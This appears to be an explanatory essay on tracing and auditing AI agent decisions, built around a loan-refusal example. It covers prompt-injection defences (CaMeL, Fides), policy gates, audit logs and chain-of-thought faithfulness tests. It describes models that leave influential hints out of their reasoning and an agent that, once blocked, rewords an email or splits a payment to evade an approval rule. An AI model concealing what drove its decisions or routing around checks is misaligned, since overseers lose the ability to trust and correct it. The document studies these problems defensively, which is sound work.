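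Deterministic software lets an investigator reproduce the original refusal, which is a valuable check on the record. But a single rerun with the corrected income might end in approval only because two possible next words were almost equally likely. The investigator still needs many runs with different random draws to find out whether the correction makes a reliable difference.

### Controlling where data can go

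Developers can avoid some of these experiments by restricting the paths that data can take, as CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) and Fides (Costa et al., Microsoft, 2025) do. Both systems are mainly meant to stop hidden instructions in emails or web pages from taking over an agent, but the labels they attach to data can also help explain a decision.

Under CaMeL, the loan application would proceed roughly as follows:

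1. A language model that sees the lender's instruction, but none of the applicant's documents, writes a short program. The program fetches the bank statement and credit report, extracts the two figures, divides them and compares the result with 40%.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It labels each document with its source and with who may read it.
3. To read the statement, the program calls a second language model that cannot use tools. The interpreter gives the resulting income figure the statement's label.
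4. When the program divides debt by income, the result inherits the labels of both documents.
5. The comparison decides whether the program declines the application. In CaMeL's strict mode, everything that happens as a result of a comparison also inherits its labels, so the refusal carries both.
6. Before each tool call, including the one that sends the refusal, the interpreter checks the labels against the lender's policies.

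If the agent also fetched a letter from the applicant's employer, and the refusal does not carry the letter's label, the letter's contents did not influence the refusal. This holds however the language models behave, provided that the interpreter works correctly and data cannot leak by indirect routes such as timing. Reruns can't guarantee this because they sample only some of the possibilities.

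The labels do not show that every listed document mattered. If the second model received all nine documents in one call, the income figure would carry nine labels, even if the model had used only one document. An investigator also cannot tell from the labels that the agent misread a document. The labels work best as a shortlist for testing. If the refusal's label lists two documents, an investigator has only three combinations to test against the original, compared with 511 for nine documents.

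Fides labels the agent's whole conversation. When a tool returns a document, Fides can store it under a variable name and show the planning model only the name. The planning model can then pass the document to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question. If the planning model opens the document, the document's label spreads to the conversation and every later step. The labels record whether data is trustworthy and who may read it, so a lender would have to extend them to identify individual documents.

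These restrictions make agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. CaMeL has particular trouble when the right next step depends on what a document contains, because the model that writes the program cannot read the document. Costa and colleagues report that Fides completes a broad range of AgentDojo tasks, but strict policies still block an agent from taking important actions based on untrusted text. A fixed program works well for a routine loan application, but not when an applicant's emails raise unexpected questions.

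### What the model learned in training

None of these methods covers the model's training text, which also influences its decisions. An applicant might suspect that a model refuses people in certain jobs because of something it learned from that text.

Influence functions estimate how much a training passage contributed to an answer. In principle, one could remove the passage, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do that with a large model for each passage. An influence function approximates the effect of giving the passage slightly more weight in training:

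influence of z on answer q ≈ −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a negative result means passage z made the answer more likely. The gradients ∇L measure how small changes to the model's internal numbers would alter that error for each text, and H describes how the error curves as those numbers change. If training on z and training on q would change those numbers in similar directions, z has a large influence.

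In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In smaller models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the answer, whereas in larger models they were more often related by theme. However, the scores rely on several approximations, and earlier research on neural networks found that influence functions can differ considerably from the results of retraining. Influence was also spread over many passages, so an investigator is unlikely to find a single passage that explains a refusal.

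OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for matching text instead. In a few seconds, it finds long word-for-word matches between an answer from one of the institute's open OLMo models and the model's training data, which contains trillions of tokens. A match helps to identify copied text or the possible origin of a false claim. It proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from that document, and the developers warn users against interpreting matches as causes. The model might have learned the same fact from a differently worded text, which OLMoTrace would miss. Steerling-8B can retrieve similar training text, but similarity is not evidence of cause either.

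Outsiders can rarely use either approach. Influence functions require the model's internal numbers and training data, text matching requires the training data, and the companies behind most leading models publish neither. Even with full access, confirming that a set of passages caused a refusal would require retraining a frontier model without them. The applicant who suspects bias would learn more from a rerun test that changes only the job title. The test could show whether the job affected the decision, though not where the model picked up the pattern.

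## Tying decisions to written rules

The lender's 40% limit uses only two figures, so when ordinary code applies it, nobody has to rerun the agent a hundred times to learn which figures decided the outcome. For half a century, engineers have tried to get the same certainty for more complicated decisions.

A written rule can determine an agent's decision or only limit its actions. "Decline if debt payments exceed 40% of income" determines the decision, so the rule and the applicant's figures explain the outcome. "Send no refusal until a loan officer has approved it" limits when the agent may send a refusal, but has no bearing on who should get a loan. A record that the agent followed this second kind of rule shows that it was allowed to act, but not why it acted, and an agent that misread a bank statement could pass every check of this kind.

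### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules. One was roughly as follows: if the organism is rod-shaped, stains Gram-negative and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6 out of a maximum of 1) that it is *Bacteroides*.

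The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could establish an identity and tested their conditions one by one. If it had no information on whether the organism grew without oxygen, it looked for other rules that could determine this, or asked the doctor. At any moment it was partway down a chain of rules, each of which depended on a conclusion from the one below.

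MYCIN's explanations came from this chain. When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was working on, the conditions it had already established and the condition that the answer would settle. Typing WHY again moved up the chain to the rule that needed this one's result. HOW moved down the chain, showing the rules behind a conclusion, and the doctor could then ask HOW about each of their conditions. A loan agent built this way could answer, if asked WHY it requested a bank statement, that it needs the income to calculate the ratio and the ratio to test the 40% limit.

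Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. MYCIN's explanations were also faithful, because it displayed the same rules it had run.

### What the rules left out

Faithful answers could still be hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that a few months after he joined the MYCIN project in 1975, he asked in an essay why one very simple rule was so difficult to understand. The rule was not to give young children the antibiotic tetracycline.

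MYCIN could display this rule but not the reason for it, which nobody had put in because the program could apply the rule without it. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for instance if a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work.

In his 1983 paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey found that MYCIN's explanations also left out strategy. One rule about meningitis checked whether the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic, which kept MYCIN from asking about the drinking habits of small children. The people who wrote the rules had put part of their medical method into the order of the clauses, but a doctor who typed WHY saw only a list of conditions, not the reason for their order.

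According to Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, the traces of first-generation expert systems generally left out the system's goals and its strategy for reaching them. Later systems, including Clancey's NEOMYCIN, represented the strategy separately so that they could explain it. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, consider raw traces better suited to debugging than to other uses, because reading them requires understanding the system's technical information.

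The lender's rule is also recorded without its reason. An applicant with large savings might ask why debt payments of 43% of income should rule out a loan. If the lender chose the limit because borrowers above it default more often, savings could be a good reason for an exception. If a regulator imposed the limit, savings may make no difference. A trace that ends at "over 40%" does not show which reason applies, so the lender should store each rule's reason with it.

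The reason stored with a rule may be mistaken. Clancey writes that in the 1970s he and his colleagues saw a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he regarded it as a design rationale that someone constructs afterwards. Such a rationale helps later readers interpret and improve the rule, but does not prove the rule correct.

### Laws written as code

MYCIN's developers had to get its rules by talking with doctors. Laws and official policies are already written down, and several governments, including those of France and New Zealand, have experimented with turning some of them into software, an approach called rules as code.

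Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021, is designed for translating statutes into code. A lawyer and a programmer go through a statute together and write the code for each provision directly beneath its text. A reader can therefore trace each line of code to the law behind it, and when the legislature amends a provision, the programmer can see which code to review.

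Statutes often give a general rule in one place and the exceptions in another. A programmer who uses an ordinary language usually has to merge them into a single sequence of conditions that no longer resembles the law. Catala keeps them apart. Suppose the lender's general limit is 40%, but the limit is 45% for an applicant with a guarantor and 35% for one who missed a payment in the past year:

| Exceptions that apply | Result |
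|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Guarantor | 45% |
| Missed payment | 35% |
| Both | Error, because the policy gives two answers |

In the last case, the program stops unless its authors have specified which exception takes priority. Ordinary code would probably use whichever condition the programmer put first, and the lender might not notice the gap in its policy.

Merigoux and colleagues tried Catala on part of the US tax code and on French family benefits, and found a bug in the official implementation. They chose laws that amount to calculations, so their success does not extend to laws that require judgement. Čyras and colleagues warn that a modern reasoning system is not explainable just because it works with symbols. If a benefit calculation passed through 200 rules, its trace would be exact, but so long that very few claimants could follow it.

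### When a language model supplies the facts

An applicant sends the lender a bank statement, and no rule engine can use it until someone turns it into facts. In a hybrid system, people encode the policy in advance, a language model reads the documents and writes down the facts in a formal language, and a solver works out what follows. A solver is a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules by logic alone. The refusal would look like this:

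| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly income = 3,000 | Language model, from the bank statement |
| 2 | Monthly debt payments = 1,290 | Language model, from the credit report |
| 3 | Decline if payments / income > 0.40 | Lending policy, as encoded |
| 4 | Payments / income = 0.43 | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 0.43 > 0.40 | Line 4 |
| 6 | Decline | Lines 3 and 5 |

A short program can check that every line follows from the lines it cites. The derivation also makes it easy to test how different inputs would affect the decision. If the income in line 1 were 3,400, the ratio in line 4 would drop to 0.379, line 5 would be false, and the solver could no longer derive a refusal.

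Solvers can also show exactly why a request cannot be met. Čyras and colleagues describe explanations that identify a set of requirements that cannot all be met and suggest which one to relax. Suppose an applicant wants to borrow 10,000, pay no more than 300 a month and finish within 24 months. Even without interest, 24 payments of 300 come to only 7,200. The lender could suggest extending the loan to 36 months, which would allow payments totalling 10,800.

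The proof in the table is valid, but the refusal is wrong because line 1 is false. The solver proved only that the lender should decline *if* lines 1 to 3 are true. It has no access to the bank statement, so it cannot check line 1. Errors are now more likely to come from translating information into the solver's input than from the reasoning.

Policies need translating too. Whoever encodes the lender's rule must decide whether "debt payments" includes payments on the loan the applicant is asking for. A solver would produce a valid proof under either reading, but the decision could change. If the new loan would cost 90 a month and the policy includes it, the correct ratio is (1,290 + 90) / 3,400, or 40.6%, and the lender should decline after all.

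Tests of hybrid systems support this diagnosis. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme translated the statutes and cases in SARA, a 2020 benchmark on US tax law, into a logic program by hand. The program solved the whole task, while the language models of the time did poorly on the same questions in English.

Logic-LM, a hybrid that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, left the translation to a language model. With GPT-4, it solved about 88% of ordering puzzles, compared with 75% when GPT-4 reasoned in ordinary text. On harder puzzles from the American law school admission test, it solved only 43%, compared with 35% for GPT-4 reasoning in text. Even after attempted repairs, only about 40% of the translations of these harder puzzles ran, and about four in ten of those gave a wrong answer. On one simpler benchmark, the hybrid did worse than GPT-4 alone.

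Current models would do far better on all of these puzzles, so the percentages are out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of failure still matters. When a translation does not run, the software can detect the failure and request another translation or pass the case to a person. But if the translation runs and contains a wrong fact, the software produces a derivation with no visible errors, so nobody has a reason to check it.

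More recent systems try to catch the silent errors by translating more than once. In 2025, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon described a system that checks statements against written policies. It translates each statement several times and tests whether the versions are logically equivalent. They report soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never certified an invalid statement. Before relying on the system, a lender would also need to know how many valid statements it failed to certify, which soundness doesn't measure. Repeated translation also helps less when every version contains the same mistake. If a badly scanned 4 looks like a 0, five translations may all give the figure as 3,000.

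The lender's best protection is to have someone check the translated facts, which is easier once a hybrid has reduced the documents to a few lines. An applicant who sees "monthly income = 3,000" before the decision can correct it if it is wrong. To check the encoded policy, the lender can run old cases through the rules and have loan officers examine every result that differs from the original decision.

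### Checking an action before it runs

Rules that limit actions need a policy gate between the model and its tools. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, and a rule makes the agent ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a family member. A lender could write a similar rule for refusals:

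```
rule @review_refusal
trigger SendRefusal
check !approved_by_officer
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the agent tries to send a refusal that no officer has approved, the software pauses for a person's input. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider its plan.

The rule is easy to read, but somebody has to write separate code for `approved_by_officer`. That code determines, for example, whether an approval from last week still counts if the applicant has sent new documents since, so an auditor needs to see it along with the rule.

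Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. A lender that used it would see a refusal go through four steps:

1. *Proposed call.* The model asks to run the tool that sends letters and supplies the applicant's details and the text. Aegis intercepts the request and suspends the agent.
2. *Evaluation.* Aegis extracts all the text from the request, even if it is nested up to 32 levels deep. It compares the text with 22 patterns that indicate known dangers, such as attacks on databases or leaks of personal data, and then tests the request against the lender's own policies.
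3. *Outcome.* Aegis allows requests with low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a policy and holds high-risk ones for a person. The reviewer sees the tool, the full request and the warning signs, and has up to five minutes to allow or block it.
4. *Record.* Aegis writes the request, the decision and any human review to a signed log.

This record explains a blocked call very well, because it can show which pattern or policy the call violated, but it explains an allowed call less well. If the loan agent misreads the income, reports a ratio of 43% and proposes a refusal, a policy that permits refusals above 40% will allow it. To catch the error, the gate would have to compare the agent's figure with the bank statement, which again requires something that can read bank statements.

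Gates also depend on accurate information about what each tool does. A tool's description may omit capabilities or side effects. A letter-sending tool, for instance, might also update the applicant's credit file. *ToolGuardian*, a security system from July 2026, therefore gathers evidence from trial runs and the tool's source code before it applies its logical rules.

Some gates compare each call with a plan of the task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes one that blocks a tool if the plan does not include it or if earlier steps are unfinished. This check uses no language model, so the same call in the same situation always gets the same verdict, though the verdict can still be wrong. One of the gate's checks scores how dangerous a call's consequences might be by looking for powerful tool names and administrative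 terms, but its threshold is so high that it blocks only attempts to gain administrative powers.

### What the tests of gates measured

Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive calls and found that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of calls. A call to a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds, so users would not notice the delay. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, gives a median of 53 milliseconds for a gate from his own company, while *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports about 0.17 milliseconds for all the checks on one call. The systems cannot be ranked on these figures because the set-ups differed, but none of the delays seems long enough to be a reason to do without a gate, though waiting for a human reviewer takes far longer.

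Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test. Yuan and colleagues compiled the attacks themselves from documented techniques, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. It also cannot stop a call that bypasses the software it is attached to.

Aegis raised six false alarms on 500 harmless calls, a rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "or" condition, such as a search for customers in one city or another, which resembles a common attack. If false alarms were spread evenly across calls, an agent that made 40 calls per loan application would trigger at least one in about 38% of applications (1 − 0.988⁴⁰). A lender whose agent often makes "or" queries would have many more interruptions until it adjusted the pattern that flags them, and another lender might have almost none.

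Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on agents that write programs, control household robots and drive cars. Their rules stopped every dangerous robot task in ten categories, while the success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But they wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express such rules, not that a new user would think of all the rules they need. On the programming tasks, the rules flagged 333 programs that someone had to inspect. The researchers judged 58 of these harmless and let them run.

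They also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the robots, the paper gives 95.6% as the precision in one place and as the share of risky cases stopped in another. It also reports a recall of 71%, so it is unclear how many dangerous actions got through.

The individual mistakes are more informative than these rates. Given examples of sensitive files, o1 wrote a rule that protected those files but missed similar ones. A rule limiting speed in fog and rain applied only to the fast lane. When told to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a lender that lets a model turn its policy into rules should still have someone read those rules. Aegis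 can also translate policies into rules automatically.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues advise extra caution about research on runtime enforcement because much of it has not been peer reviewed. AgentSpec has since appeared at a major software engineering conference. The Aegis figures come from its developers, and nobody else seems to have replicated them.

### When the log cannot settle the question

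Blocking a bad action and proving later that an action was permissible are separate tasks. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that AgentSpec keeps its account of a run in memory rather than in a durable audit record. A lender using AgentSpec could therefore enforce its approval rule perfectly and still have no record to show an auditor a year later.

Nian and colleagues consider policies that a machine can check from a record, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking one against a log has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the log cannot settle the matter. They write the last result as ⊥ and prove a proposition about when it occurs. Let π be the policy, L the log, F the set of fields needed to decide π, and S the steps of the run whose records could help to decide it. S must contain at least one step. Then

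if some field f in F is missing from the record of every step in S, π(L) = ⊥

Take the rule that a loan officer must approve each refusal before the agent sends it. To check it, an auditor needs to know which application the refusal concerned, when the agent sent it, whether an officer approved it, and when. Suppose the log contains these entries:

| Time | Action | Application | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
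| 10:02 | Fetch bank statement | 4417 | Success |
| 10:03 | Fetch credit report | 4417 | Success |
| 10:06 | Send refusal | 4417 | Success |

The log would contain the same three entries whether an officer read the file and approved the refusal at 10:05 or nobody looked at it. Any method that relies on the log alone therefore cannot determine which happened. The lender could make the log thousands of times longer by adding every prompt and search result, but this would help the auditor only if one of the additions revealed the approval.

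Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, and the proof follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable policy. The result depends on the field being necessary in the case at hand. If the rule exempted refusals with a ratio above 60%, the auditor could clear a refusal at 70% without any information about approval.

A lender can apply the proposition before launch by listing the fields that each rule needs and comparing the list with what the software will record. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of policies that can be decided from the log. If a lender has 20 rules and three depend on approvals that nobody records, its share is 17 out of 20, or 85%, and adding one field for those approvals would raise it to 100%.

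An empty approval field can also be ambiguous, because it may mean that nobody approved the refusal or that somebody did and the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues say that distinguishing events that never happened from those that went unrecorded is an unsolved problem in general, and suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. The lender could record "approval requested" and then "approval refused" or "no reply" as separate events.

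The log should also include blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the content and succeeds on the second attempt. The change might be an honest correction or a way around the rule, and the successful email alone does not show which. Similarly, an agent that needs approval for payments above 1,000 could respond to a block by making two payments of 600. The rule would allow each payment, so only the sequence would look suspicious.

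### Vague terms, conflicts and versions

Many policies contain terms that a system can't evaluate by checking a data field. The lender's policy might, for example, allow an exception for applicants with a "reasonable explanation" for missed payments. Nian and colleagues exclude such policies from their framework and list them as an open problem. Their example is a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, which is hard to check because the answer depends on what other information the recipient has.

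The lender could replace "reasonable" with a list of accepted explanations, such as illness, redundancy and bereavement. The rule would then be easy to check, but it would not cover an applicant whose bank had lost a payment. Alternatively, a language model could judge each explanation. This would cover unforeseen cases but put an opaque decision inside a readable rule. If the model rejected an explanation, the trace would show that the exception did not apply, but the only reason given would be the model's own account of its judgement.

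It seems best to have a person make the judgement and enter it as a fact, for example "explanation reasonable: no, according to officer 12, because the applicant gave no dates". The solver or gate can handle the remaining steps. The derivation then shows where the judgement was made, and the applicant knows which line to dispute. If there are too many cases for people to judge, the lender could let a model approve exceptions and send only the doubtful ones to an officer, since applicants rarely dispute lenient decisions.

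Conflicts between rules are harder to notice in a gate than in Catala. AgentSpec's formal definition applies the response of every rule that a call activates, without ranking the rules. If one rule asks a person to confirm a payment and another stops the agent, the person's approval may have no effect. A cautious convention is to apply the strictest response, so that a block overrides a referral and a referral overrides permission. This is safe for payments but less so for duties. If one rule requires the lender to answer every applicant within 30 days and another holds all refusals for review, holding a refusal too long will break the law. The lender has to set such priorities itself, and the record should include every rule that applied, even those that were overridden.

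A similar question of priority arises when a rule changes. Suppose the lender raises its limit from 40% to 45% on 1 June, and the agent decides on 2 June about an application from 28 May. If the applicant's ratio really is 43%, the agent would refuse the application under the old limit but not under the new one. The lender should encode a rule for which limit applies rather than let the agent use whatever version it finds. Salas's test, in which agents cited documents that did not govern the case, suggests that an agent might otherwise apply the wrong limit.

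The code that applies a rule also has versions. A programmer who corrects how the code defines "debt payments" changes who gets a loan, even though the policy document stays the same. A complete record therefore identifies which versions of the policy and the code were used.

### Robodebt: a known rule that was unlawful

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a partly automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. The scheme used no language model, and its central rule was simple. The government divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared this with what the person had reported.

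But entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

| In each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
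|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due | 500 | 50 |
| Apparent overpayment | 0 | 450 |

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging gives them a debt of 13 × 450, or 5,850. The government then expected people to disprove such debts, often by finding payslips several years old.

In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on averaging in this way was not valid. In 2021, when approving a class action settlement, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

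The software could have met every requirement in this section about how a rule works. An engineer could have encoded the averaging rule correctly, a solver could have derived each debt, and a log could have held every field needed to show that the software complied. The people affected could have used a derivation to find figures to dispute, such as an income of 1,000 in a fortnight when they had no work, but they would not have learned from it that the government had no right to calculate the debt that way.

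That would have required a link from the rule to the law meant to authorise it. In Catala, the programmer would have had to write the averaging code beneath a provision about fortnightly income, where a lawyer would almost certainly have noticed the mismatch. Noticing it might not have stopped the scheme, because officials went ahead even though government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not accord with the legislation.

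## Whether an agent's written reasoning shows how it decided

Robodebt's averaging rule had no basis in law, but anyone with access to the code could see how it produced each debt. A lender loses that advantage when a language model makes a judgement itself, such as whether an applicant has a "reasonable explanation" for a missed payment. The model leaves behind only its chain of thought, which might read:

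> The applicant says the bank lost the March payment but attaches no letter from the bank. All other payments were on time. Without evidence, the explanation is not reasonable, so the exception does not apply.

This reasoning looks like a built-in trace because the agent wrote it before deciding, without being asked, and only about this case. To know whether it shows why the agent rejected the explanation, we have to look at how the model produced it.

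A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes all the text so far, including what it has already written, through a fixed number of layers of calculation. This limits how much it can work out before choosing each token. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, even today's leading models can't solve a complex problem in a single pass. They write down an intermediate result and read it back as input. The sentence about the missing letter can therefore affect the decision that follows it.

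Even when the model writes "the exception does not apply", it can also base its decision on the applicant's whole file and on calculations it made before writing any reasoning. Ordinary training does not require the text to match those calculations. Developers first train a model to predict text written by people, who often justify conclusions they reached for other reasons. They then reward it for correct answers, usually by the same amount whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached them. A chain of thought is therefore only a declared link between the reasoning and the decision, and does not show that the reasoning produced the decision.

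### Planting a hint

Researchers can test the link by giving the model a reason that they control:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, for example B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer moves to D, where the hint probably caused the change.
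4. They read the reasoning in those cases to see whether it mentions the hint.

The score is

faithfulness = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

A lender could run the same test on 200 old files by adding a note that a senior officer would refuse the loan. If the note turned 80 approvals into refusals, and the reasoning mentioned the note in 20 of those cases, the score would be 25%. Some decisions change between identical runs, so the lender would also have to rerun the files without the note.

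Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions, but in their written reasoning they gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two models that had, using several types of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included answers obtained through unauthorised access to a system, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain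 the omissions.

Both models are old, and newer ones vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models on 498 questions with six types of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Across all models, the reasoning mentioned a hint about staying consistent with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

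Chen and colleagues and Young used different judges to decide what counted as a mention, which can change the scores considerably. The rise in scores for DeepSeek's models from 39% to 89.9% within a year therefore may not reflect an improvement in the models.

### Who decides what counts as a mention

Suppose an agent writes, "A professor suggests D, but I will work it out independently", and then answers D. A keyword search for "professor" would count the hint as acknowledged. A stricter reader would object that the agent denied relying on the professor.

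Young compared three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases and found that the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about an expert's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict. In the cases where a model followed such a hint, a keyword search found a mention of the expert in the reasoning or the answer 97.6% of the time, while a language model that judged the whole reasoning accepted only 53.9%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) puts the effect of the method at up to 30 points, perhaps because that figure refers to individual models or types of hint.

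The second paper also compared the reasoning with the answer that a user would see, in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to:

| Where the hint's keywords appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest score in the earlier test, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of its cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in 93.0%, and none of its 819 answers mentioned a hint. The keyword search probably exaggerates the gap a little, because keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" can appear in long reasoning for other reasons.

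A lender that stores only the justification in the agent's final answer would therefore discard much of the useful evidence. It may have no choice, because companies that sell access to leading models often provide only a summary of the reasoning, and sometimes omit even the summary. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks and found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

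### Cutting and altering the steps

A hint test can show that the written reasoning left something out. Other experiments test whether the written reasoning affected the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how confident it was. They tested three open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only cases where the reasoning had made a clear difference.

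The models' confidence in their answers usually jumped after a single sentence, well before the reasoning ended. Google's Gemma 4 often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The rest of the reasoning contained many doubts and rechecks, but the answer stayed the same.

To check this, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics:

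| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations before the model settled | Answer unchanged, alterations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early steps clearly mattered. In many runs the model held one answer with some confidence and then switched to another, and the text recorded that change. The later steps mattered less, but altering half of their numbers still changed 28% of the answers. The experiment can't show that rechecking is useless, because if a recheck had found a mistake and changed the answer, the model would have settled later. Still, an auditor who reads that the agent "looked again at the applicant's good payment record" can't assume that the second look could have changed the decision.

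In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried a cheaper test on 16 models, removing one sentence of the written steps at a time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, removing a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time. Removing a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. They conclude from such results that some models write reasoning that has little effect on their answers, while others, trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, use what they write.

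The figures for o4-mini look too high, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion.

Each review in this task is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed at random after a sentence was removed would change its answer only half the time. The 88% rate suggests that something else inflated the count, perhaps replies that the software could not read as either label. The claim about training is also partly circular, because xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classified it by its behaviour in the test.

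Removing single sentences has the same weakness as removing single documents. If either of two sentences is enough to support an answer, removing just one won't change it. One model, Kimi-K2.5, needed its written steps, which raised its accuracy on school mathematics by 94 percentage points, yet removing any one step changed about 1% of its answers.

### Whether a chain of thought explains anything

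Barez and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a sequence of sentences cannot be relied on to describe a model's computation, which is spread over many components working in parallel. They object to treating chains of thought as explanations without a causal test, but not to using them. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, similarly proposes that researchers treat a model's internal states as the main place where reasoning happens. One piece of evidence is that researchers can use these states to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing its reasoning.

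Zaman and Srivastava replied to Barez and colleagues later in 2025, arguing that the hint test does not distinguish an unfaithful account from an incomplete one, since any short text has to leave out most of what a model computed. When they let models write more, the models mentioned the hint much more often. The researchers also found that a hint could influence the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. In the loan case, a senior officer's note might lead the model to write more about late payments without mentioning the note, and those sentences might then lead to the refusal.

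That is a good argument that the text describes the computation, but it is less useful to the applicant, who would want to know about the note.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that most hint tests use hints so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough that the models had to work through them in text, the reasoning almost always showed that the models had used the hints. Chen and colleagues had raised the same possibility as a limitation of their own test.

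Together, these studies suggest that an agent's written reasoning is most informative when the task is too hard to do without it. An agent has to write out a long plan with many dependent steps. A bias against applicants from a certain neighbourhood requires no calculation, so it can affect a decision without appearing in the text. A current model can also easily divide 1,290 by 3,000 without writing out the steps.

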